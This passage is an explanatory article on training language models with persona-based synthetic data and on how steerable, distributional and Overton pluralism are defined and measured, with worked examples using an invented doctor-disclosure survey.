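# Does training on persona-diverse synthetic data make a language model pluralistic?

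## The question, the training data and three meanings of pluralism

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers shape its answers by training it on examples, which another language model can write. To create persona-diverse synthetic data, developers have a generator model answer the same questions many times, each time with an instruction to answer as a different imagined person, such as a retired nurse or a young father of three. They then train a model on these answers, hoping that it will become pluralistic, which loosely means that it can represent the range of views people hold on a contested question. Whether it does depends partly on how the training treats the variety in the answers and partly on what "pluralistic" means.

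Suppose people are asked whether a doctor should tell a patient a painful truth that the family wants hidden. In this invented example, 50% say the doctor should tell (A), 30% say the doctor should tell only if the patient asks (B), and 20% say the doctor should defer to the family (C).

Training usually has two broad phases. The first produces a base model, which has learned to continue text from a very large collection of documents and does little else. The second, called post-training, can include training the base model to follow requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares the two kinds of model on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues into unrelated scraps of internet text. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned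 model, answers in two sentences and stops.

Two post-training methods matter here. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict example answers. For a question x and an example answer y, it lowers the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), which makes y more probable. Preference optimisation trains the model toward answers that someone judged better than others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model.

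### From personas to a trained model

Persona-based data synthesis dates from June 2024, when *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Persona Hub, a collection of one billion short personas drawn automatically from web data. The paper used them mainly to generate maths problems, instructions and informative texts. Two other papers made the link to moral and political disagreement the same year. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) suggested training models on data from the population they should represent, and *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) proposed synthetic people as a test bed for pluralistic models.

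A developer begins by choosing the personas. Castricato and colleagues made 1,586 by sampling attributes from US census microdata, using GPT-4 to filter out inconsistent combinations (about 8.5%), and adding personality scores, values and quirks. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from real people: 100 respondents to the Integrated Values Survey from each of 20 countries, in proportion to each country's mix of sex, age and education. Many projects take less care. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 persona studies and found that 43% aimed at an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% explicitly discussed representativeness. The mix of personas helps to set the mix of answers. If a collection has too many young city-dwellers, 70% of its answers to the doctor question might be A, and no later step in the pipeline would correct that.

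The generator then writes a response for each persona and question. In the simplest version, the prompt contains the persona's description, the question and an instruction to answer as that person. Castricato and colleagues instead had GPT-4 write a generic answer without seeing the persona, then rewrite it to suit the persona. They assumed that the persona would always prefer the rewritten answer, and GPT-4 chose that answer 96% of the time when role-playing. Since GPT-4 also wrote the answers, this tests its consistency more than its accuracy about people. The team also recruited 80 human participants, but they were imitating personas too. Agarwal and colleagues gave the generator each respondent's actual survey answers along with the demographic profile, so it had less to infer. The generator turned this information into a scenario with a preferred and a dispreferred reply, producing about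 500,000 such triplets in all.

The amount the generator has to guess matters because language models are poor at inventing differences between similar people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time on one survey questionnaire, compared with 4 to 8% for two real respondents with the same profile. Models can also exaggerate the differences between groups. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found that when post-trained models spoke as members of political, economic and religious groups, the gaps between those groups were about twice as large as in the human data. Persona answers can therefore look varied across the whole set while varying little within each group.

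Next comes fine-tuning, and here the developer has to decide whether the persona stays in the prompt. Imagine 100 personas whose answers to the doctor question happen to match the invented shares. With the persona kept, each training example consists of a description, the question and an answer, so the retired nurse's description might go with A and that of a man who cared for his dying mother with C. With the persona removed, the developer deletes the descriptions. The training set then holds the same bare question 100 times, with A attached 50 times, B 30 times and C 20 times. If w(p) is the share of persona p in the data, and g(y | x, p) is the probability that the generator gives answer y to question x as that persona, the answers to the bare question follow a mixture:

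q(y | x) = Σₚ w(p) · g(y | x, p)

How closely the trained model reproduces q depends on the training objective, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) found that SFT moves the variety of a model's answers toward that of its training data.

*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is an example of training that keeps the persona in the model's input. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote reasoning and an answer for each situation paired with a stated perspective or demographic group, and two smaller models then learned to produce both from the same input.

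Removing the persona is a form of an older technique, context distillation, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used to get the effect of a long prompt without taking up space in the context. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) describes the general method, which is to generate answers with a full prompt and then fine-tune the model to give them in response to a much shorter one. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies it to medical and safety instructions, which the trained model then follows without having them in the prompt. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) notes that a drawback is permanent drift in the model's behaviour. These uses mostly involve one consistent set of instructions, whereas hundreds of personas who disagree about the doctor give the model a mixture of behaviours to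 learn.

If the persona is kept in the training prompt, every prompt names a perspective, so the data contain no example of the model's default behaviour, meaning how it answers when the prompt names none. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how far behaviour learned under one prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned 120 models, each under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), to show some behaviour such as mentioning goblins or praising the user. Some behaviours appeared only under the training prompt, while others appeared under all prompts. The further the training prompt's internal representation was from that of the default prompt, the more the behaviour was confined to the training prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model family and 0.59 in the other. Each run taught one behaviour under one prompt,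 so the result applies only by analogy to training on many conflicting personas. Still, it gives some reason to expect that personas resembling the ordinary assistant will affect default behaviour more than personas that resemble it less.

Finally, the developer tests the trained model on new questions, with and without a stated perspective. The developer samples many answers and uses one of several measures of agreement to compare them with people's answers.

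### Why developers try it

Ordinary post-training tends to narrow the views a model expresses. Sorensen and colleagues compared the answers of base models and their post-trained versions with survey answers from several countries. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from American answers (on a scale where 0 means identical distributions) was 0.37 before post-training and 0.53 after it. Llama 2 is an old model, but later work raises the same concern. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 15,000 people in five countries choose among chatbot replies that reflected different values, and gave the same prompts to 21 models. People's preferences varied widely in every country, but the models' English replies clustered around secular values and self-expression, in a region that contained only 41% of the human preference scores.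 The training data seem to be part of the cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the same post-training method reduces a model's variety by different amounts depending on the data, so better data might help.

The obvious remedy is to ask more people, but this is slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues later collected 233,319 human comparisons, which cover five countries. PRISM, an earlier dataset of human preferences, covers 75 countries, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that over 40% of its participants come from Britain and the United States. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a synthetic preference example at one or two cents and that of a human one at about $1.30, an estimate based on an earlier project's payments to crowdworkers.

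That comparison is weak evidence about moral variety. Banerjee and colleagues used Persona Hub to vary the users' messages, but a model with no persona wrote the answers, and they tested helpfulness and summarisation. Even on those tasks, most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, whereas the best human data on helpfulness was still improving the models at $13,000. Cheap examples are clearly useful, but adding more of them does not necessarily add more views.

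### Steerable, distributional and Overton pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues introduced the three standard definitions of pluralism in this field. A model has steerable pluralism if it faithfully gives the view of a specified person or group when asked. If it is told to answer as someone who puts the family's judgement first, it should say that the doctor ought to defer (C), for reasons such a person would recognise. Somebody has to decide which perspectives a user may ask for, and broad labels invite stereotypes. For example, "answer as a Catholic" does not specify a single view of the doctor's duty.

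A model is distributionally pluralistic if, over many samples, its answers occur in the same proportions as in a given population. If 1,000 users each asked the model the doctor question once, about 500 should get A, 300 B and 200 C. The definition is incomplete until someone specifies the population, and a model that satisfies it will also express that population's harmful opinions as often as people hold them. The randomness can also be unwanted, since a hospital, for example, would probably not want its advice line to recommend silence to one caller in five.

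Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. It requires a model's response to cover the range of reasonable views on a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. On the doctor question, a single reply would set out A, B and C. The weak point is the boundary between reasonable and fringe views, because if the developer draws it too widely, the model makes fringe positions seem more credible than they are.

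*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, calls the three meanings of pluralism "related but not interchangeable". The table illustrates why with four possible trained models, each row describing how one model responds to the doctor question when the prompt names no perspective.

| Default behaviour | Distributional? | Overton? | Steerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
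| Answers A, B and C in the shares 50/30/20 | Yes | No, each reply gives one view | Unknown |
| Always answers A, the majority view | No | No | Unknown |
| Always answers B, the middle view | No | No | Unknown |
| Lays out A, B and C every time | No, every reply is the same survey of views | Yes | Unknown |

The model that always answers B has a blended stance, meaning it gives one compromise position in place of the separate views in the data. If A, B and C are scored 1, 2 and 3, the average answer is 1.7, which is closest to B, although 70% of the people asked chose something else. A single conversation would not reveal the blended stance, because B is a reasonable opinion and a model that answers in proportion to the views in the data would also sometimes give it. Only repeated sampling can tell the two models apart.

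Every entry in the last column is "unknown" because a model's default behaviour does not show what it can do on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products by default but switches to vegan recipes once it learns that the user is vegan. A model that always answers A may still argue well for C when asked, or it may have lost that ability.

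Describing a spread of views and sampling from it are also separate abilities. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose the likelier one in all 200 calls, even though it gave the right figures when asked to describe the distribution. So a model might correctly report that half of people would tell the patient and still give every user the same verdict.

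A model can match a whole population and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% and 20% choose some option, and a model that swaps the two figures. The model's overall share is correct at 50%, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points. They also warn against treating a synthetic persona as equivalent to a measured population, and this warning applies to the pipeline. If 100 personas split 50/30/20 over the doctor and the trained model reproduces that split, it has matched the generator's distribution of opinions, and a survey of people is still needed to find out whether that distribution is accurate.

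## How the pluralism of a trained model is measured

Researchers measure distributional pluralism by comparing a model's answers with either its training data or the opinions of real people, and the result can depend heavily on which they choose. Suppose the generator's personas split 70/20/10 on the doctor question while people split 50/30/20. A model that reproduced its training data perfectly would still have to change one answer in five to match the people.

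### Comparing two sets of shares

That figure of one in five is a total variation distance, the simplest of the common measures. For a target distribution P and a model's distribution Q, it is half the sum of the differences in each answer's share:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵧ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Suppose 50% of people answer A, 30% answer B and 20% answer C. A model's distance from the people is half the sum of the absolute differences between its answer shares and theirs. A model that always answers A has a distance of ½(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5, and one that always answers B has a distance of ½(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.2) = 0.7.

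Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence starts from the average of the two distributions, M = ½(P + Q), and measures how far each of them lies from it:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σᵧ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / M(y)]

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Some papers report its square root, the JS distance, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

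The collision ratio depends only on how often answers repeat. The chance that two randomly chosen people agree about the doctor is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Two replies from a model that always answers A are certain to agree, so its collision ratio is 1/0.38, or 2.63. Skobelev and colleagues also use the inverse of the collision probability as an effective number of answers, which is about 2.6 for the people and 1 for the model.

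The table applies all three measures to six possible models, with 50/30/20 as the target.

| Model's shares of A/B/C | Total variation | JS divergence | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 (matches people) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 33/33/33 (even split) | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 60/40/0 (never answers C) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1.37 |
| 20/30/50 (shares reversed) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 100/0/0 (always A) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 2.63 |
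| 0/100/0 (always B) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 2.63 |

The collision ratio is a good test for mode collapse but a poor test of whether a model has the right views. It is the same for the model that always answers A and the one that always answers B. It is also 1, the ideal value, for the model with the shares reversed, which gives half its users an answer that only a fifth of people hold. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model close enough to its target must have roughly the right collision probability, but a model can have the right collision probability and still be far from its target.

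Total variation and JS divergence mostly agree, but they rank the model that never answers C and the model with reversed shares in opposite orders. JS divergence penalises a model more heavily for never giving an answer that people do give. Still, a reader can't tell from either number alone that a model has dropped an answer. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70/20/10 and a model that predicts 70/30/0. The total variation is only 0.1, although the model never gives the answer that one respondent in ten chose. They recommend reporting rare answers separately.

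Both measures also ignore the order of the answers. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also reports the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of answers that has to move by how far it has to move along the scale. If A, B and C sit at 1, 2 and 3 on a scale, a model that always answers A and a model that always answers B, the compromise, are both 0.7 from the people, because B is never more than one step from anyone's view. If people were split slightly more evenly, such as 45/30/25, the model that always answers B would have the lower distance. A low Wasserstein distance is therefore weak evidence against a blended stance unless the collision ratio is also near 1.

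Total variation can also miss errors that cancel out across groups. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model swaps the opinions of two groups, and total variation is 0 for the population but 0.6 within each group. The collision ratio also misses the swap, since it is 1 in both groups. Scoring each group separately can solve this problem, but it requires choosing how to summarize the scores. Weighting by size lets a large group hide errors in a small one, equal weights give a handful of respondents a lot of influence, and reporting the worst group highlights whichever score is noisiest.

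### Getting the shares out of a model

These formulas assume that the model's shares are known. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three of several ways to estimate them. The first is to read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters as its next piece of text. The second is to collect samples, which in this study meant having the model write 30 answers in a row. The third is to ask the model to state the percentages.

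Meister and colleagues first tested models by telling them how biased a coin was and asking them to simulate flipping it. The probabilities the models assigned to heads and tails were far from the bias they were given, but the sequences of flips and the percentages they wrote were much closer.

In the main test, five models had to give the opinions of named groups, such as Democrats or the people of a given country. The test used 100 contentious questions from American surveys, 100 from international surveys, and a new survey about which of 235 books people would want to read. The table gives the average total variation for GPT-4, with two simple guesses for comparison.

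| Method | Average total variation from human answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 states the percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4 writes 30 answers in a row | 0.278 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.363 |
| GPT-4's option probabilities | 0.550 |
| Everything on the group's most common answer | 0.712 |

GPT-4 could describe a group's opinions fairly well, but the probabilities it assigned to the answer options were less accurate than an even split because they were concentrated on one or two answers. Every model did better at stating percentages than at writing samples. The error for samples was 9% higher with GPT-3.5 and 44% higher with Anthropic's Opus. Sampling noise accounts for some of this gap. Even thirty draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average, so a small difference between two models on 30 samples is very weak evidence that one is more accurate.

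Meister and colleagues conclude that option probabilities understate the information about opinion that models have learned, which is a good reason for a pollster to ask for percentages. Distributional pluralism, however, concerns the spread of answers across separate users, which option probabilities closely match if each user asks once and the model replies with a letter. Asking for thirty answers in a row is a more forgiving test, because the earlier answers remain in the context and the model can balance later ones against them. For a model that reasons or writes a paragraph before giving its answer, the safest method is to sample many full replies in separate conversations.

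The five models date from 2024 or earlier, so these gap sizes are out of date. Jang, Kim and Lee's later experiment with GPT-4o supports the basic distinction. It was a stricter test because each answer came from a separate call. Other researchers have used formats other than multiple choice, which requires someone to fix the possible views in advance.

### Measuring the spread of views in free text

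Long answers rarely match word for word, so the chance of an exact repeat is useless for comparing them. Skobelev and colleagues generalise this collision probability by averaging a similarity score between 0 and 1 over pairs of answers, instead of counting exact matches. The result depends on which similarity score is used. One based on vocabulary might treat "tell her the truth" and "never tell her the truth" as near duplicates.

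Another approach is to sort text into groups and compare the groups' shares. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, did this with book reviews. For each book, they split 1,000 human reviews into sentences and used software to group sentences with similar meanings. They then assigned sentences from other human reviews and from model-written reviews to the same groups. They measured Overton pluralism by the percentage of groups that a model reached, and distributional pluralism by the JS divergence between the groups' shares in human and model-written reviews. Some models and prompts came close to covering the full range, but rare perspectives still appeared too rarely. In one condition, a model wrote each review as a different persona from Persona Hub, which made GPT-4.1 mini's reviews less repetitive. However, book reviews are very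 different from moral disagreement, and sentences about the same subject can be grouped together even if they take different sides.

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measured how much of the range of human responses models cover. They converted human and model responses into points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and calculated the share of human responses that had a model response nearby. For comparison, they did the same with a second human sample of the same size in place of the model's. The second human sample covered about 89% of the first. Five models covered an average of 35% in a task about unusual uses for objects, 39% in a word-association task and 47% in Harry Potter fan fiction. Nearly all the models' responses lay close to a human response, but they clustered around the more typical ones.

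Sampling more randomly raised coverage of unusual uses from 21% to 50%, while the share of model responses that resembled a human one fell from 97% to 92%. A study of persona training therefore needs to hold the sampling settings fixed. Otherwise, variety that came from the settings could look like an effect of the training data.

### Counting the views in one reply

Distributional measures are unsuited to Overton pluralism. The model that lays out A, B and C whenever someone asks about the doctor can get the worst possible score. If a researcher records "all three views" as a fourth answer, the model's total variation distance from the people's answers is 1.

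Overton measures compare the views in a reply with a reference set of views that people support. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish coverage, the fraction of the reference views that appear in the reply, from validity, the fraction of the reply's views that appear in the reference set. If the reference set is A, B and C, a reply that gives only A has a coverage of 1/3 and a validity of 1. A reply that gives A, B, C and a view that nobody in the reference population supports has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 3/4. Scoring coverage alone would encourage developers to train models to give long lists of views.

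The hard part is deciding what belongs in the reference set and when a reply includes it. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) left both decisions to people. Its benchmark, OvertonBench, is based on 60 contested questions and 1,208 Americans chosen to match the census by age, sex, ethnicity and political party. Each participant took three of the questions and, for each one, wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

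An algorithm uses the votes to group people who agree and disagree with the same statements, and each group counts as one viewpoint. It chooses the number of groups separately for each question. A reply covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The OvertonScore is the fraction of viewpoints covered, averaged over the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, the algorithm found six viewpoints. A reply that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 0.33 (2/6) unweighted and 0.66 weighted.

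The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with an average of 0.39. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.17, so the typical reply covered more than one. When viewpoints were weighted by group size, the average was 0.48, and only DeepSeek V3 beat 0.52, the score for covering just the largest group every time. Even counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it gave only 0.69.

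The 0.39 is based on participants' ratings of how well a reply represented them, not on whether the reply mentioned their view. Someone might give a 3 to a reply that states their view fairly and then spends two paragraphs on the opposite one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that noisy ratings within large groups may explain why models so often failed to cover the majority. Small groups have few raters. With three questions each, the 1,208 participants average about 60 people per question, so a viewpoint with 5% support is judged by only about three people.

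A blended stance could also score well on felt representation. If people who favour A and people who favour C both found B, "tell the patient only if she asks", mostly acceptable, a reply that gave only B would cover all three groups. Whether this happens is an empirical question, but because it could, a high OvertonScore does not prove that a reply contains several views.

A model's score on one set of topics is also a poor guide to its score on another. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score on the 15 questions about American politics and the lowest weighted score on the other 45, which covered subjects such as work, religion and family.

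### Using a model as the judge

Human studies like this are too expensive to repeat after every training run, so most projects automate some of the work. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) used an early method that starts from a fixed list of values for each situation. A classifier then decides whether the model's reply entails each value, meaning that a reader could infer the value from the reply. This is cheap, but it doesn't check whether the list itself is right.

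*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) shows that matching replies to reference views can be unreliable. Only 48% of the entries in its dataset of machine-written, human-reviewed perspectives were free of redundant perspectives before cleaning. Automatic matching on text similarity also went wrong predictably, because several sentences from a reply could match the same reference view, and words repeated from the question made unrelated views look alike. Fu and colleagues therefore masked the repeated words and allowed each reference view only one match.

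*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PluralEval, which builds its reference set from what people write unprompted. It breaks the comments in Reddit threads into single opinions, groups those that make the same point and summarises each group. A language model then judges whether the tested model's reply entails each summary. The dataset has about 1,200 threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts, so it is much broader than OvertonBench. But Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and nobody asked the commenters whether the model's replies represented them.

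In the paper's public peer review, Mundada and colleagues reported that the judge agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 test pairs, half of which should have matched. In most of its errors, the judge accepted an opinion that was on the right subject but differed subtly from the reference. A reviewer asked for evidence that higher scores correspond to what people perceive as pluralism. Mundada and colleagues replied that such a test would be hard to run because raters would need to know every view in the crowd.

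They also argued that the leniency affects all models equally and so leaves comparisons between them intact. Results from OvertonBench cast doubt on that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each participant would rate a reply, given the participant's written view and their ratings of other replies to the same question. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the participant's ratings of the other seven replies gave an error of 0.70, so Gemini's predictions were only slightly better.

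Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human scores and the judge's scores. This overstates the agreement, because they replaced the human ratings for one model at a time and then ranked all eight, so seven of the eight scores in every comparison still came from people. Using the paper's figures to rank all eight models by the judge's scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Most of the drop comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh on the human scores and first on the judge's. Without it the correlation is about 0.68. The scores are close together and come from only 15 questions, so some of the human ranking is probably noise too. Still, a developer who picked the model the judge scored highest would have chosen one of the models that people found least representative.

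Other evidence suggests caution about automated judges. *Modular Pluralism* compared its method's replies with those of the strongest alternative and found an advantage in win rate of 16.5% with human judges and 45.8% with GPT-4. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can count and match opinions, found that models tend to overcount viewpoints and misread arguments that concede a point to the other side. Such concessions are very common in replies that set out several views. Automated judges seem able to detect a large change between two versions of the same model, but detecting small differences between unrelated models requires human raters.

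Scores called "Overton" can also measure different things. Majer and colleagues count the views across a model's pooled replies, and one of PluralEval's reviewers objected that PluralEval does the same, whereas OvertonBench scores each reply separately. A persona-trained model that gave each user one view, in the right proportions, would score well on pooled replies and badly on single ones.

The wording of the prompt can also change the result. Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer opposing views after the user revealed a belief. A test of default behaviour therefore needs questions that do not hint at the answer the user wants.

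### Testing a requested perspective

Steerable pluralism seems easier to measure, because the researcher can name a perspective and check whether the model gives the matching answer. *Modular Pluralism* reports this accuracy for stated values and social and political personas. Accuracy is a suitable measure when the perspective determines the answer, as it does for someone who puts the family's judgement first.

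Accuracy works badly for groups whose members disagree, because it gives a higher score to a model that exaggerates the group's most common answer. Suppose that people who have nursed a dying relative split 25/25/50 between answers A, B and C to the doctor question, and that the test counts only C as correct. A model that reproduced this split would score 50%. A model that answered 10/15/75 would score 75%, and one that answered C for every member would score 100%.

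Wu and Bodhwani propose comparing the steered model and the default model with the same human data:

Δ = D(default, group) − D(steered, group)

Here D is a distance such as total variation, and a positive Δ means that steering brought the model closer to the group. If the default is 50/30/20, it starts 0.30 from the group. The model that always answers C is 0.50 away, so Δ is −0.20, which correctly shows that steering moved it further from the group. But the milder caricature is only 0.25 away, so Δ is +0.05 and it counts as an improvement, even though the model overstates the group's leaning by 25 points.

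Real models produce caricatures of this kind. When Meister and colleagues asked models to answer as Democrats, the models overstated Democrats' interest in reading. On average, 13% of the simulated answers about a given book were "very unlikely" to read it, compared with 33% of real Democrats' answers, and 25% were "very likely", compared with 12%. Showing the models the group's real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced the error.

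To detect exaggeration, researchers have to measure the differences between groups directly. Chae and colleagues calculate the average JS divergence between each country's answers and the average of all the countries, then divide the figure for simulated respondents by the figure for real ones. A result of 100% means the simulation preserved the size of the differences, a lower result means it shrank them, and a higher result means it exaggerated them.

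The measure was first tested on real survey answers that had been deliberately distorted. Increasing every country's departure from the average by half raised the measure to between 231% and 254%. The JS divergence from the true answers, which is the usual measure of error, reached at most 3.9% of the median error in simulations by real models. Even erasing all differences between countries produced at most 9.3% of that error. Models' other mistakes are so large that a researcher looking only at JS divergence could easily miss either distortion.

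Chae and colleagues then tested four models with three kinds of persona. When the prompt gave only the respondent's country, the differences between countries were 184% to 501% of their real size. With detailed profiles of personality, beliefs and lifestyle, they were only 14% to 59% of their real size. Yet the detailed profiles had the lowest JS divergence in six of eight comparisons, so a developer who chose personas by that measure would often have picked the ones that most understated national differences. The procedure drew the profile details without regard to country, which may account for much of the flattening.

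As Chae and colleagues acknowledge, this measure records how far countries are from the average but not in which direction, so two countries could swap places without changing it. Checking whether the simulated countries come in the same order as the real ones would reveal such a swap. Wu and Bodhwani also suggest including questions on which the groups hardly differ. A model that steers faithfully should give nearly the same answers for every group on those questions, while one that relies on stereotypes will probably give different ones.

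## What theory predicts about training on mixed viewpoints

In theory, supervised fine-tuning on mixed viewpoints should teach a model to reproduce the mixture. If the training answers to the doctor question are 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, the model with the lowest possible loss gives the three answers in those shares. Preference optimisation has a different target, and with the same population it can produce a model that answers B almost every time.

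### Why cross-entropy favours the mixture

Let q(y) be the share of answer y in the training data and m(y) the probability that the model gives it. Averaged over the data, the cross-entropy loss on one question is

−Σᵧ q(y) log m(y) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ m)

H(q), the entropy of the data, measures how varied the answers are, and training the model cannot change it. KL(q ‖ m), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the model's shares equal the data's and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's distribution matches the data's.

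The table gives the average loss of five models on the doctor question, using natural logarithms.

| Model's shares of A/B/C | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50/30/20 (matches the data) | 1.03 |
| 60/30/10 | 1.08 |
| 33/33/33 | 1.10 |
| 98/1/1 (nearly always A) | 2.31 |
| 1/98/1 (nearly always B) | 3.23 |

The blended stance does worst because the loss on a training example depends only on the probability that the model gave to that exact answer. Answering B does not lower the loss just because B is close to both A and C. Squared error, which SFT does not use, is lowest when the guess is the average. People who expect a language model to average out conflicting opinions may have this kind of loss in mind.

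If the persona stays in the prompt, each description creates a separate input, and the argument applies to each input separately. The best model gives g(y | x, p), the generator's own distribution of answers for that persona. If the developer removes the personas, they all share one input. Adding up their losses, weighted by each persona's share w(p) of the data, gives

−Σₚ w(p) Σᵧ g(y | x, p) log m(y | x) = −Σᵧ q(y | x) log m(y | x)

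The right-hand side is the ordinary cross-entropy for q, the mixture of persona answers defined earlier, so the best model reproduces q. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same fact, that a model that exactly fits answers chosen by two groups will reproduce the weighted mixture of their choices.

A model trained with personas kept in the data can also produce the mixture of viewpoints if the developer gives it a random persona from the same list for each user. But data with the personas removed contains no requests for a particular perspective, so the derivation does not predict how well a model trained on it can be steered.

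The argument also covers replies of several sentences, because the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the pieces of text that the model writes one at a time). Suppose that 60% of C replies open with "Her family", compared with 10% of A and B replies. C's share is 20% before the first word and 0.12/(0.05 + 0.03 + 0.12), or 60%, after "Her family", so the best model then continues with a C reply 60% of the time. Further wording typical of C raises that share again, so a well-trained model varies its view between replies much more than within one.

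All this assumes that the variety is still in the data at training time. Dierking and colleagues point out that when every question has one fixed target answer, the optimal model puts all its probability on that answer. A developer who had 100 personas answer each question and then kept only the best-rated reply would be training a model with a single stance. If the generator hedges when it plays people with firm opinions, B will be too common in the data, and the trained model will learn to hedge too.

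### How far an imperfect model can stray

Real models only approximate the optimum. Skobelev and colleagues worked out how the approximation affects the collision probability, the chance that two answers agree. Imagine training the same model many times on fresh samples of data. If p is the target distribution, C(p) its collision probability and b the difference between the average trained model and the target, the expected collision ratio is

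E[R] = 1 + [variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b] / C(p)

The variance (how much the trained models differ from one another) and the squared bias ‖b‖² can only raise the ratio. The alignment term 2 p·b is positive if the average model gives too much probability to answers that are already common, and negative if it gives too much to rare ones.

For example, suppose half of the training runs produce a model with shares of 60/25/15 and the other half produce 40/35/25. The average is exactly 50/30/20, so there is no bias, but the average collision probability is 0.395 instead of 0.38. Random error alone makes the models' answers slightly too similar. If every run instead produced 40/33/27, the squared bias would add 0.016 to the 0.38 and the alignment term would subtract 0.054. The collision probability would be 0.34, so the model's answers would be too varied.

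Skobelev and colleagues tested this on two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew, training 10,000 small models on each. The models for the first language started with random weights. Their output was too varied with the least data and mostly too uniform with more. The models for the second language had already learned to favour a few common tokens. After training on only 500 sequences, their collision probability was about 4.5 times the target's. The alignment term was negative at that point, and the differences between runs accounted for the excess. A persona-trained model that repeats itself may therefore have had too little data.

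The same paper proves a limit on the error:

|C(p) − C(m)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ m)

If the KL divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. With a target of 0.38, the model's collision probability must lie between 0.28 and 0.48, equivalent to 3.6 and 2.1 equally common answers respectively. The actual error is usually smaller. For example, a model with shares of 57/27/16 has a KL divergence of about 0.01 and a collision probability of 0.42.

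A low KL divergence also limits total variation. Pinsker's inequality, which Skobelev and colleagues use in their proof, limits it to at most √(KL/2), or about 0.07 for a KL divergence of 0.01.

Developers observe only the loss, which is the sum of the KL divergence and the entropy of the data. A loss of 1.04 on the doctor question would be excellent if the entropy were 1.03 but mediocre if it were 0.90. For multiple-choice data with many responses to each question, developers can estimate the entropy from the responses. This is much harder for free text, where almost every reply is unique.

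### How decoding narrows the answers

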